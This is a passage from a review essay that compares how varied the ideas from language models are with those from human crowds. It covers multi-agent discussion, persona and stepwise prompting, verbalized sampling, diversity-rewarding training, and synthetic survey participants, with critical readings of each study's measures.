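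GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in a uniform style of about 100 words, and five people then rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing the source. Creativity, the product of the two ratings, averaged 0.297 for the model teams and 0.151 for the human teams. Usefulness was about equal, so nearly all of the gap came from novelty (0.532 against 0.309). The best model idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48, but this comparison favours the model teams because they supplied 13 times as many ideas. Comparing the top 5% of ideas from each group depends much less on the number of ideas, and the model teams still led, averaging 0.53 against 0.37.

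These are ratings of single ideas, so they do not show how varied the pool is, even though some teams mixed DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The humans also worked in teams that talked together from the start, not as a crowd of people answering alone. In Girotra and colleagues' experiment, teams that worked this way produced fewer and weaker ideas.

Discussion did raise GPT-4.1's ratings. Teams of agents averaged 0.212 when they generated and rated ideas without discussing them, and 0.308 when they repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the old ones. A lone agent scored 0.253. The form of discussion hardly mattered for o3 with a high reasoning setting, perhaps because the model already works through alternatives before it answers. Teams of six agents did no better than teams of three.

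In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) directly examined the effect on the pool's range. In each session, agents with assigned roles discussed a research topic, and an editor agent turned the discussion into one proposal. They ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics for every arrangement they tested, mostly with DeepSeek-V3. They measured each pool with the Vendi score, which gives the effective number of distinct proposals by discounting near-duplicates. In side-by-side comparisons, the score agreed with five expert judges 87% of the time.

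Team structure made a large difference. Groups of agents playing junior researchers on equal terms scored 8.08 for variety, while groups playing experts from different fields scored only 4.65. Assigning varied expertise, the obvious way to imitate a diverse committee, gave the narrowest pool of ideas, though a model judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality (8.50 out of 10 against 7.88). Seniority alone did not narrow the pool, because senior personas produced more variety than junior ones when all the agents could address each other as equals. The researchers attribute the narrowing to the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

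Larger groups cost more and barely widened the range of proposals. The Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, so the score itself rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. The researchers present the fall as a sharp loss of efficiency, but each session yields one proposal however many agents take part, so there was little reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

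Two changes to the discussion helped DeepSeek-V3. When agents wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's, the discussion started from a much more varied set. When the researchers split the agents into subgroups, diversity recovered partway through and criticism stayed livelier. Both changes resemble letting people think alone before they meet. Within a single session, the ideas also spread out over successive rounds, even as the group settled on a general direction. One discussion can therefore look varied even though 50 such discussions end in similar places.

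This is good evidence that the form of a discussion affects the pool of ideas, but weaker evidence that discussion itself narrows it. The main comparisons are between ways of organising a discussion, and an editor merged the ideas in every one. The study's conclusion that interaction, rather than the model, causes the collapse also fits poorly with its finding that GPT-5.1's proposals stayed in the same narrow region under every role and arrangement tried. When the researchers repeated part of the work with teams that mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the team structures ranked in the same order, so mixing models from different companies did not remove the effect of a bad arrangement.

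### The comparison that is still missing

The evidence favours spending a budget of 100 answers on several models rather than one typical model, and keeping the sessions separate at least until each has produced its ideas. Pooling greatly increases the measured distance between answers but may add few distinct ideas. A model that already gives varied answers, or answers in an unusual form, probably adds more than another model that answers like the rest.

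None of these studies tests that advice on a realistic brief. Wenger and Kenett include people and several models but no repeated sessions. Jiang and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues include repeated sessions of many models but no people. Hu and colleagues include people and mixed teams but rate ideas one at a time, and Chen, Tong and colleagues measure whole pools without a human crowd. A direct test would give one brief to 100 people, to the most varied single model 100 times, and to a mixture of models 100 times in total, then count the different ideas in each pool. It would also need to repeat the count at 1,000 answers, because a mixture's main advantage may be rare ideas that a single model almost never produces.

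## Can prompting or training close the gap?

A single model may not need to be combined with others if prompts can give its separate sessions different starting points. The best evidence that they can comes from Deng and colleagues' fitness-product data. GPT-4o was far behind people when its sessions received only the brief, but with other prompts it matched them and then covered more kinds of idea than they did.

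### A different person for each session

Each of the 99 people wrote ten ideas for fitness products, one after another, and 99 sessions of GPT-4o did the same. In two further conditions, the researchers gave each session its own persona and told the model to generate ideas from that person's perspective. One condition used 99 well-known figures, mostly from the fitness industry, such as Chip Wilson, founder of the yoga-clothing company Lululemon. The other used personas chosen at random from a public collection of more than 200,000 invented people. They included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, an award-winning ink chemist and a father who appreciates ballet. Few of them had anything to do with fitness.

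| Source of the ideas | Categories covered, out of 28 | Category combinations, 990 ideas | Category combinations, 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 208 | 59 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 23 | 89 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, fitness founders | 27 | 164 | 50 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 27 | 208 | 57 |

With ordinary personas, GPT-4o produced nearly as many combinations as people in the small pools (57 against 59) and the same number in the large ones (208).

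The improvement came from more varied first ideas. Ten people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, while ten first ideas from sessions without a persona covered only 8.7. Founder personas raised the figure to 12.3 and ordinary personas to 14.1. After the first idea, people and the model without a persona both added about 1.02 new categories with each further idea. The gap between them therefore came almost entirely from the first ideas, as knowledge partitioning predicts.

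The persona collection supplied the kind of differences that people develop by living separate lives. Terwiesch and colleagues had similar success with student personas on their own brief. Neither result shows that a persona proposes what a real person of that description would propose. Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment addresses that question more directly.

Ordinary personas also made each list narrower, adding only 0.88 new categories per idea, even though the lists differed more from one another. Founder personas lowered the rate less, to 0.99, a drop that could be due to chance.

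### Ten titles before ten ideas

The second study tried to reduce the influence of early ideas on later ones. The researchers told GPT-4o to list ten ideas as short titles, make them bolder and more different from one another, and then expand each into a sentence. They call this chain-of-thought prompting, the usual name for telling a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

People followed a matching procedure in which they wrote ten short summaries on one page, then saw them again and were asked to make each one more distinct and expand it. After the researchers removed people who gave very short answers or spent too much time on other screens, 83 remained, so each condition in the comparison has 83 people or sessions and 830 ideas.

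| Category combinations in 830 ideas | One idea at a time | Titles, revision, expansion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 85 | 152 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 190 | 240 |

With both techniques, GPT-4o covered 22% more combinations than people did without special instructions. The stepwise prompt raised the number of new categories per idea from 1.02 to 1.35 without a persona and from 0.88 to 1.07 with one. For people it stayed about the same, at 1.02 and 1.04.

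Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to people's difficulty abandoning a line of thought on request, just as someone told not to think of a white bear thinks of one. Low effort could also explain it, since revising ten summaries is tedious and paid participants can meet the survey's requirements by adding a few words to each.

This study makes as strong a case as any that prompting can close the gap. It used a 2024 model, a free list of personas and a few lines of instruction, and compared the results with human ideas for the same kind of product.

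### How much of the lead survives

The lead over people depends on writing all ten ideas in one response. When the researchers applied the revision step to lists that GPT-4o had written one idea at a time, combinations rose only from 85 to 103 without personas. With ordinary personas, revision at best produced a tie with people. Combinations rose from 190 to 203, against 196 for people, but in pools of 100 ideas the revised persona sessions had about 57, slightly below the 59 for people.

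Revision may not explain the larger gain in the one-response version either. The prompt asked GPT-4o to return only the finished ideas, and GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning stage. If it followed the prompt, it never wrote the short titles and had nothing to revise. Most of the gain probably came from telling it that no two ideas should be the same and having it compose all ten together. The study had no condition that asked for ten ideas at once without the other steps, so its results don't show how much each of these contributed.

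The result carries over to newer models. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with gpt-5.6-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model they used in August 2026, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the number of category combinations in pools of up to 990 ideas, where the human figure is 208.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | gpt-5.6-sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief alone | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Stepwise prompt | 162 | 144 | 135 |
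| Fitness founders | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Ordinary personas and stepwise prompt | 264 | 263 | 274 |

The newer models' ideas were less diverse than GPT-4o's when they received only the brief, but about as diverse or slightly more so with both techniques. The change is sharpest in the first ideas from gpt-5.6-sol, ten of which covered only 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. The minimum is 3, when all ten share the same goal, need and product form, so almost every fresh session opened with the same kind of product. Not every recent model is this narrow, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's first ideas covered 9.1 categories. Deng and colleagues suggest that training for reliability may have concentrated gpt-5.6-sol's output on one answer, but they did not test this.

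The advantage of ordinary-person personas over founder personas is also shrinking. It was 44 combinations with GPT-4o, and 26 and 19 with the two newer models. Founder personas were slightly ahead in both newer models on the average number of labels on which two ideas differ. It seems safest to use many different personas without worrying much about how ordinary they are.

The human crowd remains ahead on one measure, embedding distance from the centre. Deng and colleagues report 11.6 for people, while the best prompt gave 10.1 for GPT-4o and gpt-5.6-sol and 11.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This measure probably overstates the diversity of people's ideas, because their phrasing varies more. But the claim that models exceeded people rests on one 28-category scheme for one product field, and models assigned the labels.

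Deng and colleagues also did not measure whether the additional ideas were good. They argue that earlier studies have established the quality of model ideas, and that later development can improve a weak idea but cannot restore a missing one. But the earlier studies mostly rated ideas from ordinary prompts, and an unusual idea, such as an ink chemist's idea for a fitness product, may fall into a new category because nobody wants it.

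*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), which searches for sets of personas that make a model's output more creative, suggests that prompting for originality can make ideas less useful. An expert persona scored 2.28 for originality and 4.39 for utility. The persona sets from the search, combined with a prompt that encouraged creativity, scored about 3.3 for originality and about 3.4 for utility. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much the best few ideas improve, which average ratings do not show.

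### Asking for several answers and their odds

Personas give each session a different prompt, whereas verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, uses the same prompt to request five responses, each with an estimate of its probability. To get less common answers, the user can also ask that every probability be below 0.10.

As with the coffee jokes, a model tends to repeat the same answer across separate requests but not within one list. If you also ask for probabilities, the most likely response describes how jokes are distributed, which may preserve more of what the model learned before post-training. When the researchers asked for US states in this way, Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. Plain requests kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas.

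*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) fits this account. In one of its examples, a model returned the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. The corrections it tests include telling the model its own measured frequencies, naming mode collapse in the prompt, and showing it 20 examples in the right proportions. If a model can describe a distribution but not sample from it, it makes sense to ask for the description.

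Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes with models from several companies, collecting 30 responses to each prompt. Diversity by embeddings was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with plain requests. They also paid people to rate pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One response per request | Plain list | Responses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
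| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, the probabilities added more than the list did, but the poems still fell between "very similar" and "somewhat dissimilar".

The quality cost varied by model. In the poem test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored quality out of 100, and diversity is on a scale where 100 is the maximum:

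| Model | Diversity, plain | Diversity, with probabilities | Quality, plain | Quality, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 68.6 | 63.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8 | 17.0 | 60.6 | 69.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13.2 | 26.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 41.5 |

Quality fell in six of the nine models, by 0.3 to 7.2 points, stayed the same in one and rose in two. Zhang and colleagues call the quality comparable, which is fair as an average but less so for GPT-4.1 or Llama. The largest improvement was in poems by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the judge.

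Variants of the method balanced diversity and quality differently, at least for GPT-4.1. When the model also reasoned step by step, its diversity rose to 25.6 but its quality fell to 60.5. When it gave its responses over several turns, five at a time, its quality was 69.6, slightly above the plain request, but its diversity reached only 16.2.

An independent check, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), was less favourable. It compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for all the answers at once, on questions that have many correct answers. Given room for 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct ones with the simple request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Much of that difference arose because the original prompt put its instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. With both versions in the user's message,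 the simple request covered 92.8% and verbalized sampling 87.2%. With both in the system prompt, they covered 76.3% and 77.6%. Requesting probabilities therefore made little consistent difference in this test. Listing facts is easier than inventing ideas, but the simple list is worth trying first.

### Planning the directions first

Long lists bring back fixation, and lists from separate sessions can still overlap. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) tested a method for avoiding both problems on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models wrote slogans, very short stories and unusual uses for objects, and each pool had 150 responses.

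The change that used the fewest extra tokens was one added sentence telling the model to make its response stand out from others that might be generated for the same task. Although the model had no access to those other responses, average embedding distance rose by 0.04 to 0.06, while token use rose by only about 10%.

In the more effective method, the model first proposed five broad directions for the task in one planning session. The researchers then ran 30 separate sessions for each direction, with the same added sentence. Average distance rose by 0.13 for Gemini, 0.17 for GPT-5.4 and 0.25 for Claude. On average, a sample of seven or eight of these responses was spread as evenly across clusters of meaning as all 150 from plain independent sessions. For GPT-5.4, the method used 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain sessions. Showing the model earlier responses and asking for something different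 widened the pool just as much but used 3.7 times as many.

Quality scores held steady or rose, but they came from software, and nobody rated whether the responses were useful. Programs that other researchers had validated for judging creativity scored the uses and stories. The slogan score measured how rarely the slogans reused one another's phrases, which is close to measuring diversity, but the main result held when Ibrahim and colleagues dropped the slogans. The comparison included no people. The diversity scores were based on embeddings, and such scores can rise without many new ideas, as they did when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their metaphor prompts.

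Another weakness of the design is that it may give different organisations similar ideas. All 150 responses depend on one plan, and a model that often repeats the same ideas may also repeat the same plans. Two companies that use the method on the same brief could each get a varied pool, but the two pools could be nearly the same. Ibrahim and colleagues measured variety only within each pool, so their data don't show whether this happens. Personas from a large outside collection reduce this risk, because two companies are unlikely to draw the same ones.

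Another way to get different starting points is to have models do their intermediate reasoning in different languages, as Xu and Zhang (2026) did in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*. Pooling samples from several languages increased diversity further, including coverage of cultural knowledge and values.

### Rewarding variety during training

Prompts can only bring out answers to which a model still gives some probability. Training can change the probabilities themselves. Ordinary reward training scores each answer separately, so it has no reason to keep a second good idea once it has found the best one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed the reward so that it also depends on what else the model says. Their method, called DARLING, works in three steps:

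1. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt.
2. A classifier, trained on human judgments, decides which answers have the same meaning. Each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it.
3. The reward for each answer is its quality score multiplied by its diversity.

In the researchers' illustration, two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun on "bug". Each pun differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while the remaining two jokes each have a diversity of 1. The reward is quality multiplied by diversity. If the puns have a quality of 0.9 and another joke has 0.7, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.7, so training favours the other joke despite its lower quality. If that joke's quality were 0.5, it would earn 0.5, less than either pun.

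Multiplying quality by diversity keeps the model from converging on its best idea. Suppose a model has two ideas, with qualities of 1 and 0.8, and gives the better one in a share p of its answers. In a large group of answers, the reward is 1 × (1 − p) for the better idea and 0.8 × p for the other. Training makes the idea with the higher reward more common, so p settles where the two rewards are equal, at 1/1.8, or about 56%. If the reward were quality alone, p would move toward 100%.

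The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts users had sent to chatbots. They compared DARLING with training for quality alone and, for the smaller model, with an earlier method called DivPO. DivPO teaches a model to prefer the most unusual of its good answers to the least unusual one.

| Model and training | Distinct answers per prompt | Win rate on general requests |
|---|---|---|
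| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DivPO kept more variety than quality-only training but won fewer comparisons, which is the usual tradeoff. DARLING did better on both variety and quality. Li and colleagues attribute the higher quality to the model trying different answers throughout training, which helps it find better ones. DARLING mostly prevented a loss of variety in the small model and raised the number of distinct answers by 44% in the large one.

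GPT-4o judged the win rates, and one of the researchers' examples suggests a drawback that these rates may not capture. A user asks for a single online shop for a leather wallet and adds that no explanation is necessary. Before training, the large model answered "Amazon" all four times. Afterwards its answers were more varied (Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again), but each included several lines of justification. The comparisons are all between models, so they don't show how close the trained model comes to a human crowd.

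Later methods differ mainly in how they balance variety against quality. *Creative Priming* (2026) surveys several of them. Diversity Quality Optimization scores a group of answers with a determinantal point process, a formula that gives a high value to dissimilar answers and almost no extra value for near-duplicates. Vector Policy Optimization gives the model several rewards, so that different answers can score well on different ones.

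*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) goes further than DARLING by making variety the main goal and quality only a minimum requirement. The model first receives more pretraining to improve its creative writing, and reinforcement learning then rewards varied stories as long as they follow the prompt and reach an ending. For an organisation that will use only its best idea, this is riskier than multiplying the quality and diversity scores, because an answer that barely meets the minimum can get the same reward for being unusual as an excellent one.

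*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give a different kind of answer after each of a set of special markers. A user could then request every kind in turn instead of relying on repeated random draws to find them.

Developers may have their own reason to adopt such training, since variety also helps models learn. A model that practises maths by trial and error learns little if all its attempts follow the same route. *PRISM* (2026) reports that a model trained to vary its output on demand kept its variety during later reinforcement learning on maths and code, while a conventionally fine-tuned model lost it. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) teaches a model during instruction training when to switch into more creative passages. In tests on Qwen3 8B, this training alone did not consistently improve maths performance, but it gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point.

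## Can simulated people stand in for a diverse crowd?

A synthetic participant is a language model that answers as a described person in place of a human respondent. In the fitness-product experiments, personas only had to make a model's sessions differ from one another, whereas synthetic participants are supposed to predict what real people would say. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) notes that several companies now sell access to panels of synthetic participants. It separates three uses that differ in how much they demand of the model: trying out questions, replacing a human sample in a comparison, and forecasting how a population will react to a policy or product. In *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), simulated adults with different skills judge Canada's national AI strategy.

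A synthetic crowd could be useful in two ways to someone collecting ideas. It might give the same ideas that a particular human crowd would have given, or it might give different ideas that vary just as widely.

### From a demographic line to a two-hour interview

The simplest way to simulate a participant is to put a line of demographics, such as age, gender, race and political leaning, before the question. Argyle, Busby and colleagues made the original case for this method, which they named silicon sampling, in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They argued that a model trained on many people's text contains many biases, so a suitable first-person backstory can elicit the attitudes of a particular group. Researchers can choose backstories that match a population, even if the training text over-represents some groups. Argyle and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3 and found evidence that it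 reproduced patterns of attitudes in US politics.

Richer descriptions came next. In 2024 an AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The researchers put each transcript into a model's prompt, told the model to answer as that person, and compared the results with the person's own answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, because the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The revised version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* by Park, Zou and colleagues, uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares several kinds of description:

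| Source of the answer | Share matching the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from both survey and interview | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

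The interviews clearly help, and much of the benefit remained when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript. The simulations still matched 67.1% of answers. But a ratio such as 85% is less impressive than it looks, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same calculation (59.3 / 79.5), and a crowd built that way would have no diversity. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which develops such simulations, but they designed the study and collected the data before that.

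Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested a similar idea on unfamiliar questions. They built a "digital twin" of each participant from the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then gave people and twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations that knew only demographics, 0.734 for a model told nothing about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the correlation between a twin's answer and its human's averaged 0.20.

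The two studies' results differ partly because they asked different questions. Park and colleagues gave their simulations either other answers from the same survey or an interview that touched on related parts of life, then had them predict attitudes. The extra material did not help in the study's economic games, where people divided real money. Writing an idea for an unfamiliar brief is probably closer to Peng and colleagues' new studies than to a standard attitude survey, so the survey gains may not carry over.

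### Why the answers vary too little

A model can predict individuals fairly well and still fail to reproduce the diversity of a crowd. Suppose 60% of a group would answer yes to a question and 40% no, and the personas don't help predict who would say which. The best guess for each member is yes. Each guess has a 60% chance of being right, but the simulated group is unanimous. Drawing each answer at random in a 60:40 ratio would restore the disagreement, but on average only 52% of the answers would match those of the real people (0.6² + 0.4²).

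Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' answers. It came closer to people's choices in the economic games than any of the prompted simulations did, even though it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

The most consistent finding about synthetic participants is that their answers vary too little. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as different people. Its averages were close to those of a real survey, but its answers varied less, and they changed with the wording of the prompt and the date of the run. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's finding that models misrepresent identity groups and understate the differences within them.

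More detailed personas reduce the problem but don't remove it. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model with no persona than to those of the people they represented (an average gap of 0.175 against 0.252 on a scale of 0 to 1). In Park and colleagues' study, the spread of answers was 70% of the human spread with demographics alone and 87% with both survey and interview. Given only demographics, the older GPT-4o produced answers that varied almost as much as people's, so newer models do not necessarily make more varied crowds.

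The averages are not especially accurate either. The twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking about ten people. Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center concluded in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys estimate US public opinion poorly, with particularly large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which uses GPT-5.4, also found meaningful differences from human samples, whether the answers were generated by a quick method or a slower one.

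*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, part of the same Pew report, also found that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. A pool of ideas from such personas could therefore seem diverse because each persona is a caricature of its group, while lacking the ordinary disagreements within groups.

The twins also tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers, unlike the people they represented. This matters for ideas, since a birdwatcher's fitness ideas differ from a programmer's partly because of what each does not know. A persona changes what a model emphasises, but it doesn't remove the rest of its knowledge. Twins can't simply take over as judges either, because they rated ideas as less creative when they believed a person had written them.

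How well a synthetic sample appears to work also depends on how researchers build it. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared 252 configurations, with differences including the model, the prompt format and the amount of background, and found that defensible choices could change the conclusion. A researcher who tries several setups and reports only the best one can therefore make a synthetic crowd look more faithful than it is.

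### The same writers, real and simulated

Most of this research uses questions with fixed answer options. Dong and Yakura tested whether simulated people can match the variety of a human pool on open-ended questions. In March 2026 they recruited 644 writers, 318 of them native English speakers and 326 with one of 34 other native languages. Each writer completed four metaphors, giving what an experience felt like and why. The experiences were the most boring class they had sat through, the most disgusting thing they had eaten or drunk, the worst film or programme they had watched, and the messiest room they had lived in.

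The researchers assigned the writers to three conditions. Some wrote without AI. Others received five complete metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could adopt, change or ignore. The rest wrote their own metaphor first, and GPT-4o then suggested only explanations for it. To discourage outside help, the survey ended the session of anyone who switched away from its browser tab twice, which happened 65 times.

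Dong and Yakura measured how similar each metaphor, without its explanation, was to the centre of its pool, meaning the other metaphors on the same topic in the same condition. Higher figures mean a less diverse pool:

| Writing condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI explains the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |

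Suggested metaphors made the pool less diverse for both groups, while suggested explanations left it about as diverse as before. But when the researchers included the explanations in the embeddings, the pools with AI-written explanations were also more uniform than those without AI. AI help made the phrasing more alike even where the ideas stayed different.

The non-native speakers' pool was significantly more diverse than the native speakers' both without AI and with suggested explanations. With suggested metaphors, the difference was 0.006, which could be due to chance. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI-written ideas erased the advantage of linguistic diversity, but the evidence is weak because their direct test of whether the advantage shrank was not significant (p = 0.28).

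In the two AI conditions, non-native speakers could work with the model in their own language and have the result translated. The 37% who did so had the lowest average similarity (0.421, compared with 0.427 for non-native speakers who used English and 0.442 for native speakers). This is consistent with the idea that people draw on different associations in their first language. But these writers chose the option themselves, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

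Another 351 people rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI. Non-native speakers' unaided metaphors were about as good as native speakers', so the variety of their metaphors did not come from weak answers. Suggested metaphors raised native speakers' scores for novelty and surprise by about 4.8 points, and both groups' scores for fit and explanation by 3 to 4 points. The gains in novelty and surprise were larger for the weakest metaphors than for the strongest. The average writer therefore had a reason to use suggested metaphors, even though they were the kind of help that narrowed the pool most.

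Dong and Yakura then built a persona for each writer from their questionnaire answers. The prompt gave the person's age, gender, ethnicity, native language, education, income, social standing, politics and use of AI. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B each wrote metaphors as these people, on the same four topics and with the same request to avoid clichés.

Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, including the one with suggested metaphors. Average similarity to the centre was about 0.56 for Claude, 0.57 for Qwen and 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Claude's pool was 75.3% as diverse as the pool people wrote without AI. That percentage appears to be based on defining diversity as 1 minus the similarity, and the size of the gap depends on the formula. If the similarities are converted to average pairwise distances, two of Claude's metaphors are about 83% as far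 apart as two human ones.

The researchers tried two ways to make the simulated pools more diverse. First, they had the personas of writers who had used their native language write in that language and then translate. Similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.61 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.56 to 0.53 for Claude, still above the 0.457 of the least diverse human pool. Second, they raised the temperature to as high as 2.0 for GPT-4o mini and Qwen. Similarity levelled off at around 0.50. Only GPT-4o mini at 2.0 fell below that level, and 14.3% of the words it wrote at that setting were gibberish.

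This is careful evidence that demographic personas do not recreate a varied group of writers. Dong and Yakura go further and call the shortfall a structural constraint that better prompting would not remove. But they did not try asking for several metaphors at once, planning directions in advance or using more distinctive personas, which have all made pools of ideas more varied in other experiments. They also argue that using several companies' models would not help, but they measured each model's pool separately, and the combined pool can be more varied than any one model's.

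### Why product ideas gave a different answer

With ordinary personas, GPT-4o covered as many kinds of fitness product as people did. The two experiments differ in at least four ways:

| | Deng and colleagues | Dong and Yakura |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Categories of product | Embedding similarity to the pool's centre |
| Personas | Invented people with particular jobs and interests | Real writers' demographic details |
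| Task | Propose a fitness product | Describe a personal experience by metaphor |
| Ideas per session | Ten in sequence | One per topic |

The choice of diversity measure probably explains much of the disagreement. Deng and colleagues also scored their product ideas by distance from the pool's centre. People scored 11.6, while ordinary personas scored 8.5 with GPT-4o, 9.9 with gpt-5.6-sol and 10.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With this measure alone, they would have reported, like Dong and Yakura, that personas fall short of people in every model. GPT-4o's score is 73% of the human score, close to Claude's 75.3% on the metaphors, but the match is partly a coincidence because the two studies used different embedding models.

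It is less clear which measure is right. Embeddings may exaggerate people's lead, and the 28 categories don't capture differences between products of the same kind. Personas may cover the same range of product kinds as people but with less variety within each kind, in which case both results would be correct.

The personas also differed in how much useful detail they gave the model. One of Dong and Yakura's prompts describes a 31-year-old white man with a graduate degree and a household income of $30,000 to $39,999 who places himself at 4 out of 10 on a social ladder. None of this suggests what his worst meal was like. Deng and colleagues' personas included a veterinary technician who advises farmers and a football fan who makes scrapbooks about South American clubs. Such details supply vocabulary and settings, even when they are unrelated to fitness. The effect of native-language prompts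 is consistent with this, since they are a stronger cue than demographics and did widen the pool.

The task may also matter, because some questions draw on personal memory more than others. Someone asked about the most disgusting thing they ever ate starts from a real event that few others share. A persona has no such event, so the model has to invent one, and it tends to invent a typical one. A request for a fitness product relies less on private memory and more on general knowledge, which a model has plenty of. Dong and Yakura warn that their result may not extend beyond short metaphors.

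The number of ideas per session looks like the weakest explanation. GPT-4o with ordinary personas matched people on first product ideas and added less variety with each later one, so short sessions should have suited the personas. Still, asking for ten metaphors at once might have led the models beyond their most obvious answers.

Even the product result does not show that personas can replace the people, because the two groups could have produced the same number of category combinations without producing the same combinations. The invented personas also did not describe the people in the human sample. This may not matter to a manager who only wants more options, but one who wants to know what customers would propose needs evidence that the personas' ideas overlap with theirs.

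### An experiment to separate the explanations

The easiest test would reuse Dong and Yakura's published data. Researchers could label each metaphor by what it compares the experience to, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for metaphors about time, and compute the effective number of comparisons in human and simulated pools of the same size. If the gap nearly disappeared, the embedding measure would be the main cause of the gap. If it remained, the human pool would be more varied in its ideas as well as its phrasing.

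Separating the other causes requires one experiment that varies them together. A few hundred people would each give a short interview and then answer two briefs, one for a product and one about a personal memory. Half would write one idea per brief and half would write ten. A model would answer the same briefs at both list lengths under three kinds of persona: the participant's demographic details, an invented character with a particular job or interest, and the participant's own interview. This would produce 12 simulated pools to compare with four human ones. Researchers would score all the pools using embeddings, category labels, and human judgments of whether two answers express the same idea.

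If the models trail because their personas lack detail, the human lead should shrink when the model gets an invented character or an interview instead of demographics. If they trail because they lack memories, the lead should be larger for the memory brief than for the product brief, and interviews should help only when they cover the relevant experience. If they trail because each session produces only one idea, the lead should shrink when sessions ask for longer lists.

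The experiment should also split the human crowd at random into two halves and count how many ideas from one half appear in the other. This overlap is the fair target for a simulation, because even a second group of real people would not reproduce all of the first group's ideas. If a synthetic crowd matched the human pool's diversity but overlapped with it much less than the two halves overlap with each other, it would add ideas, but the human crowd would still be worth asking.

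## Do the results hold for strategy and for the future of AI?

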